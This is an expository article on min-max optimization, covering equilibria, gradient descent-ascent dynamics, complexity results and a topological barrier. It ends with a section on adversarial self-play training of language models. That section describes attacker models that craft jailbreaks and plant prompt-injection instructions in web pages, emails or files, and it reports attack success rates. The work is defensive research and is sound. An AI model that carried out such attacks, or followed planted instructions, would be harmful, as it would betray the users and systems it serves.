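Bounding the parameters does not guarantee a pure Nash equilibrium. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives the example f(x, y) = (x − y)², where the first player chooses x between 0 and 1 to minimize f and the second chooses y between 0 and 1 to maximize it. If the first player moves first, its best choice is x = 1/2, and the second player can then make f equal 1/4. If the second player moves first, the first player copies y and f is 0. These two values would be equal if the game had a pure equilibrium, so it has none.

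Jin and colleagues point out that many training problems have a natural order. Someone who trains a classifier to withstand manipulated images chooses the classifier first, and an attacker who can see it then chooses the manipulation. The first player should minimise the worst case,

φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y).

The best x is the first player's pure maximin strategy. It exists whenever f is continuous and the allowed parameters form closed, bounded sets, but finding it is NP-hard in general.

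### Three local targets

Gradients describe f only near the current parameters, so researchers use targets that a player can check locally:

- At a **stationary point**, both gradients are zero. If the parameters have bounds, a gradient may also point out of the allowed region.
- At a **local Nash equilibrium**, no small change in x alone lowers f and no small change in y alone raises it.
- At a **local minimax point**, no small change in y raises f, and no small change in x lowers f once the second player has responded with the best y nearby.

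Every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point, and every local minimax point of a smooth function is stationary if the variables are unconstrained. Neither converse holds. Jin and colleagues disprove the first with the function f = −x² + 5xy − y², which is stationary at the origin. The first player can lower f by moving x away from 0 while y stays at 0, so the origin is not a local Nash equilibrium. But the second player's best response to x is y = 2.5x, which raises f to 5.25x². Since this is positive whenever x ≠ 0, the origin is a local minimax point.

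In gradient descent-ascent, both players follow their own gradients at once:

new x = x − (η/γ) · ∂f/∂x, new y = y + η · ∂f/∂y.

Here η is the second player's step size, and the first player's is η/γ. The table shows what happens near the origin when η is very small.

| f(x, y) | Local Nash | Local minimax | Equal steps (γ = 1) | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² − y² | yes | yes | attracts | attracts |
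| −x² + 5xy − y² | no | yes | play circles | attracts |
| x² + 5xy + y² | no | no | play circles | repels |
| −x² + xy − y² | no | no | repels | repels |

In the second row, taking larger steps lets the second player follow the first closely enough to punish any deviation. With η = 0.1 and γ = 4, the distance to the origin shrinks by about 5% per step in the long run, whereas with equal steps of 0.1 it grows by about 10%. The third row is the same game with the roles reversed, so its origin is a solution only if the second player moves first.

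No fixed ratio γ works for every function. For −10x² + 7xy − y², the origin is again a local minimax point, but it attracts play only if γ exceeds 10. Jin and colleagues prove that as γ goes to infinity, the attracting points are exactly the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases. Strict local Nash equilibria attract play at every ratio.

A local minimax point may be far from the best choice, and the best choice may not be stationary. For f = 0.2xy − cos y, with y between −2π and 2π, the first player's best choice is x = 0, and the second player can respond with y = π or y = −π. Following the gradient at (0, π), the first player lowers x. But if x falls below 0, the second player does better near −π, where f is higher than before. A second player who takes only small steps would miss that response.

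### Cycles that the usual repairs do not remove

In matching pennies, plain gradient steps spiral outwards and the extragradient method spirals inwards. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, show that this advantage can vanish when the payoff changes slightly. One of their examples is

f(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4),

where ε is a small positive number. Let r be the distance from the origin. In continuous time, r²/2 changes at the rate ε(y² − y⁴). On a circle of radius r, y² averages r²/2 and y⁴ averages 3r⁴/8, so play drifts outwards if r² is below 4/3 and inwards if it is above. Play therefore approaches a cycle with a radius of about 1.15. The only stationary point is the origin, and it is not a local minimax point, because the second player gains by moving away from it.

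The extragradient method pulls play inwards, but the pull is proportional to the step size, so the outward drift exceeds it as the steps shrink. Hsieh and colleagues prove that gradient descent-ascent, extragradient and optimistic methods all share the attracting sets of the same continuous-time process, even with noisy gradients. If the steps are small enough and shrink over time, the methods converge to such a set with probability close to 1 from any starting point near it. Alternating the players' updates does not change this. Averaging the parameters over time can make them settle, but possibly at a point that is not stationary.

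In another of their examples, play that starts very close to a stationary point near (0.08, 0.4) converges to it. An unstable cycle surrounds this point, and play that starts outside the cycle ends up on a larger one. Hsieh and colleagues call the point desirable, but the second player can raise f there by changing y alone. By the definitions above, it is a solution only if the second player moves first.

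When the paper was written, it was not known whether cycles like these occur in the training of large networks. The paper presents the examples as a warning that training can converge without reaching even a stationary point.

### The cost of finding an approximate solution

Suppose we accept any point where neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most δ. How hard it is to find such a point depends on δ. Let G be the steepest slope of f and L the fastest rate at which its slope changes, and take G = L = 1 and ε = 0.01. If δ is below ε/G = 0.01, every point qualifies. If δ is below √(2ε/L) ≈ 0.14, at least one point always qualifies. If δ is about as large as the whole parameter region, there may be none, and Daskalakis and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard.

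In the middle range, finding a solution is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a finite game. Algorithms that can only look up f and its gradient at chosen points need a number of queries exponential in at least one of G, L, 1/ε and the number of parameters. A single player who minimises a function with values between −1 and 1 needs only on the order of L/ε steps, because each step lowers the function by at least some minimum amount and the function cannot go below −1. This argument does not apply when two players push f in opposite directions.

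This proof required constraints that make the values allowed for x depend on y, which networks trained against each other normally don't have. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that the problem is PPAD-hard even without such constraints, when every parameter just lies between 0 and 1. Many hardness proofs for equilibria make one player imitate the other, but in a zero-sum game the imitated player then wants to escape the imitator. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead combine two PPAD-hard problems in one function, so that every solution of the game solves one of them. These are worst-case results, and a particular pair of networks may be much easier to train.

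### The homological barrier

Even unlimited computing time would not remove the obstacle described by Soleymani, Farina and colleagues in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (2026). Their target is the set of all stationary points, including those where a gradient points out of the allowed region. They consider learning rules with three properties:

- The rule is deterministic and continuous, so nearby parameters lead to nearby parameters.
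- It leaves every point of the target set where it is.
- It brings play close to the target set from all starting points within a common number of steps.

Soleymani and colleagues prove that no rule has all three properties if the target set has a hole, as a loop does, while the space of strategies has none. (Homology is the part of topology that counts holes.)

Suppose the target is a loop inside a box and some rule has the three properties. We can shrink the loop to a point inside the box. If we apply the rule enough times to every stage of this shrinking, all the stages land in a thin tube around the loop. The original loop does not move, because the rule leaves its points in place, and the stages still form an unbroken shrinking, because the rule is continuous. The loop would therefore shrink to a point without leaving the tube, which is impossible because the tube has the same hole as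 the loop.

A simple game has such a target. Each player chooses a point in a three-dimensional cube with sides from 0 to 1. The first player, who now maximises, receives

φ(x) + ½ · |x − y|², where φ(x) = x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₂,

and the second pays it. The second player's best response is to copy x, so at a stationary point only the slope of φ matters to the first player. The points where it cannot raise φ by a first-order change are the centre of the cube and a loop along six of its edges, from (0, 0, 0) through (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) back to the start. At (t, 0, 0), for example, the slopes are 0, t − 1 and −t. The first player would like to lower the last two coordinates, but they are already 0.

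None of these points is a local Nash equilibrium in the sense used above. φ is 0 everywhere on the loop, so if the first player moves a short way along it while the opponent's copy stays put, the first player gains half the squared distance. The points on the loop are still exactly the first player's pure maximin strategies, because the second player can always hold the payoff to φ(x) by copying x, and φ is never above 0 in the cube and equals 0 only on the loop. The theorem also applies to this set of maximin strategies if each is paired with its copy.

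The barrier applies to gradient descent-ascent, extragradient, optimistic and momentum methods, and to rules whose step sizes change over time. It does not apply to randomised or discontinuous rules, rules that steer towards one chosen solution, or rules that keep moving along the loop. Play may still approach the loop from almost every starting point.

The barrier also survives small changes in the payoffs if the target is the set of approximately stationary points, with a suitably small tolerance.

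### Image generators and robust classifiers

In a generative adversarial network, which Goodfellow and co-authors introduced in 2014, a generator produces artificial images and a discriminator tries to distinguish them from real ones. Daskalakis and colleagues describe training with gradient methods as often unstable, oscillating or divergent. A popular method is to update the discriminator five times for each update of the generator, which has much the same effect as a larger γ.

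Training a classifier against worst-case changes to its inputs is often easier, because the attacker can start a new search at every step. If each search comes within ε of the strongest attack, the classifier can follow the gradient of its loss under the attack found. Jin and colleagues prove that this brings the classifier close to a stationary point of the worst-case loss φ. The squared slope of a smoothed version of φ falls as 1/√T over T steps, down to a level proportional to ε. This method avoids the cycles of gradient descent-ascent, but a stationary point of φ may not be the best classifier.

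### Attacking and defending language models

Since 2025, researchers have trained language models in the same adversarial way. An attacker writes requests meant to elicit harmful answers, and a defender learns to resist them while still helping with harmless requests.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, have one model play both attacker and defender in a zero-sum game, while another model scores the answers. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every request safely. A refusal scores 0, so the defender can guarantee 0 by always refusing. The defender's equilibrium strategy is a maximin strategy, so it guarantees at least 0 against any request. *MAGIC* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a sequential game in which the defender must respond optimally to every possible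 request, including those the attacker doesn't use.

Training did not reach this equilibrium. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave harmful answers to 74% of the adversarial requests in the WildJailbreak test set before training and to 37% afterwards. Liu and colleagues say that an exact equilibrium is hard to achieve in practice.

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) train separate attacker and defender models, arguing that a model that can write good attacks is bound to be unsafe as a defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request without changing its intent, the defender answers, and a third model compares pairs of answers. The attacker wins if the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. The game is not zero-sum, because an attacker rewarded for every bad answer could win by making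 the defender produce gibberish.

Each player also pays a penalty for moving away from its original model. If players could set the probability of every possible text separately, the penalty would give the game exactly one equilibrium. This proof does not cover the parameters of a network. The table shows how often attacks on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model succeeded:

| Attack | Original model | After training |
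|---|---|---|
| Prepared attacks from HarmBench | 31.6% | 4.7% |
| Prepared attacks from WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 8.5% |
| PAIR, which adapts its wording to the defender | 45.0% | 7.2% |
| GCG, which searches for unreadable text | 61.6% | 25.3% |
| The trained attacker, ten attempts per request | 55.6% | 11.3% |

These figures show a large improvement, but they do not show whether play reached the equilibrium, where some attacks might still succeed, or how much the game itself contributed. When the attacker learned only to write in the correct format, the defender did nearly as well on HarmBench (5.1%) but worse on WildJailbreak (16.6%).

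*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, describes the largest published experiment. Its attacker specialises in prompt injection, planting instructions in a web page, email or file that the defender will read. The attacker can test drafts on the defender before it submits one, so it is the second mover. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works within the rules, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task. Training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models.

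In a smaller controlled run, the attacker's success rate rose whenever it found a new kind of attack and dipped when the defender learned to resist it. Wallace and colleagues also tested saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the defender. Later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against every defender. If training had cycled, as in matching pennies, later attackers would have lost to some of the earlier defenders.

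Attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders reduced this problem, because an attack that worked on one often failed on others. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) also found that attacks became less varied when they trained one attacker and one defender in alternation, although the defender became competitively safe.

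OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. On held-out attacks, tasks and domains, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test. These results show improvement, but an equilibrium would also require that no other attacker could do better. Littman's football players did well until they faced a challenger trained specifically to beat them. Training a new attacker against the frozen GPT-5.6 would be a similar test and would give a better estimate of the remaining deviation gain.
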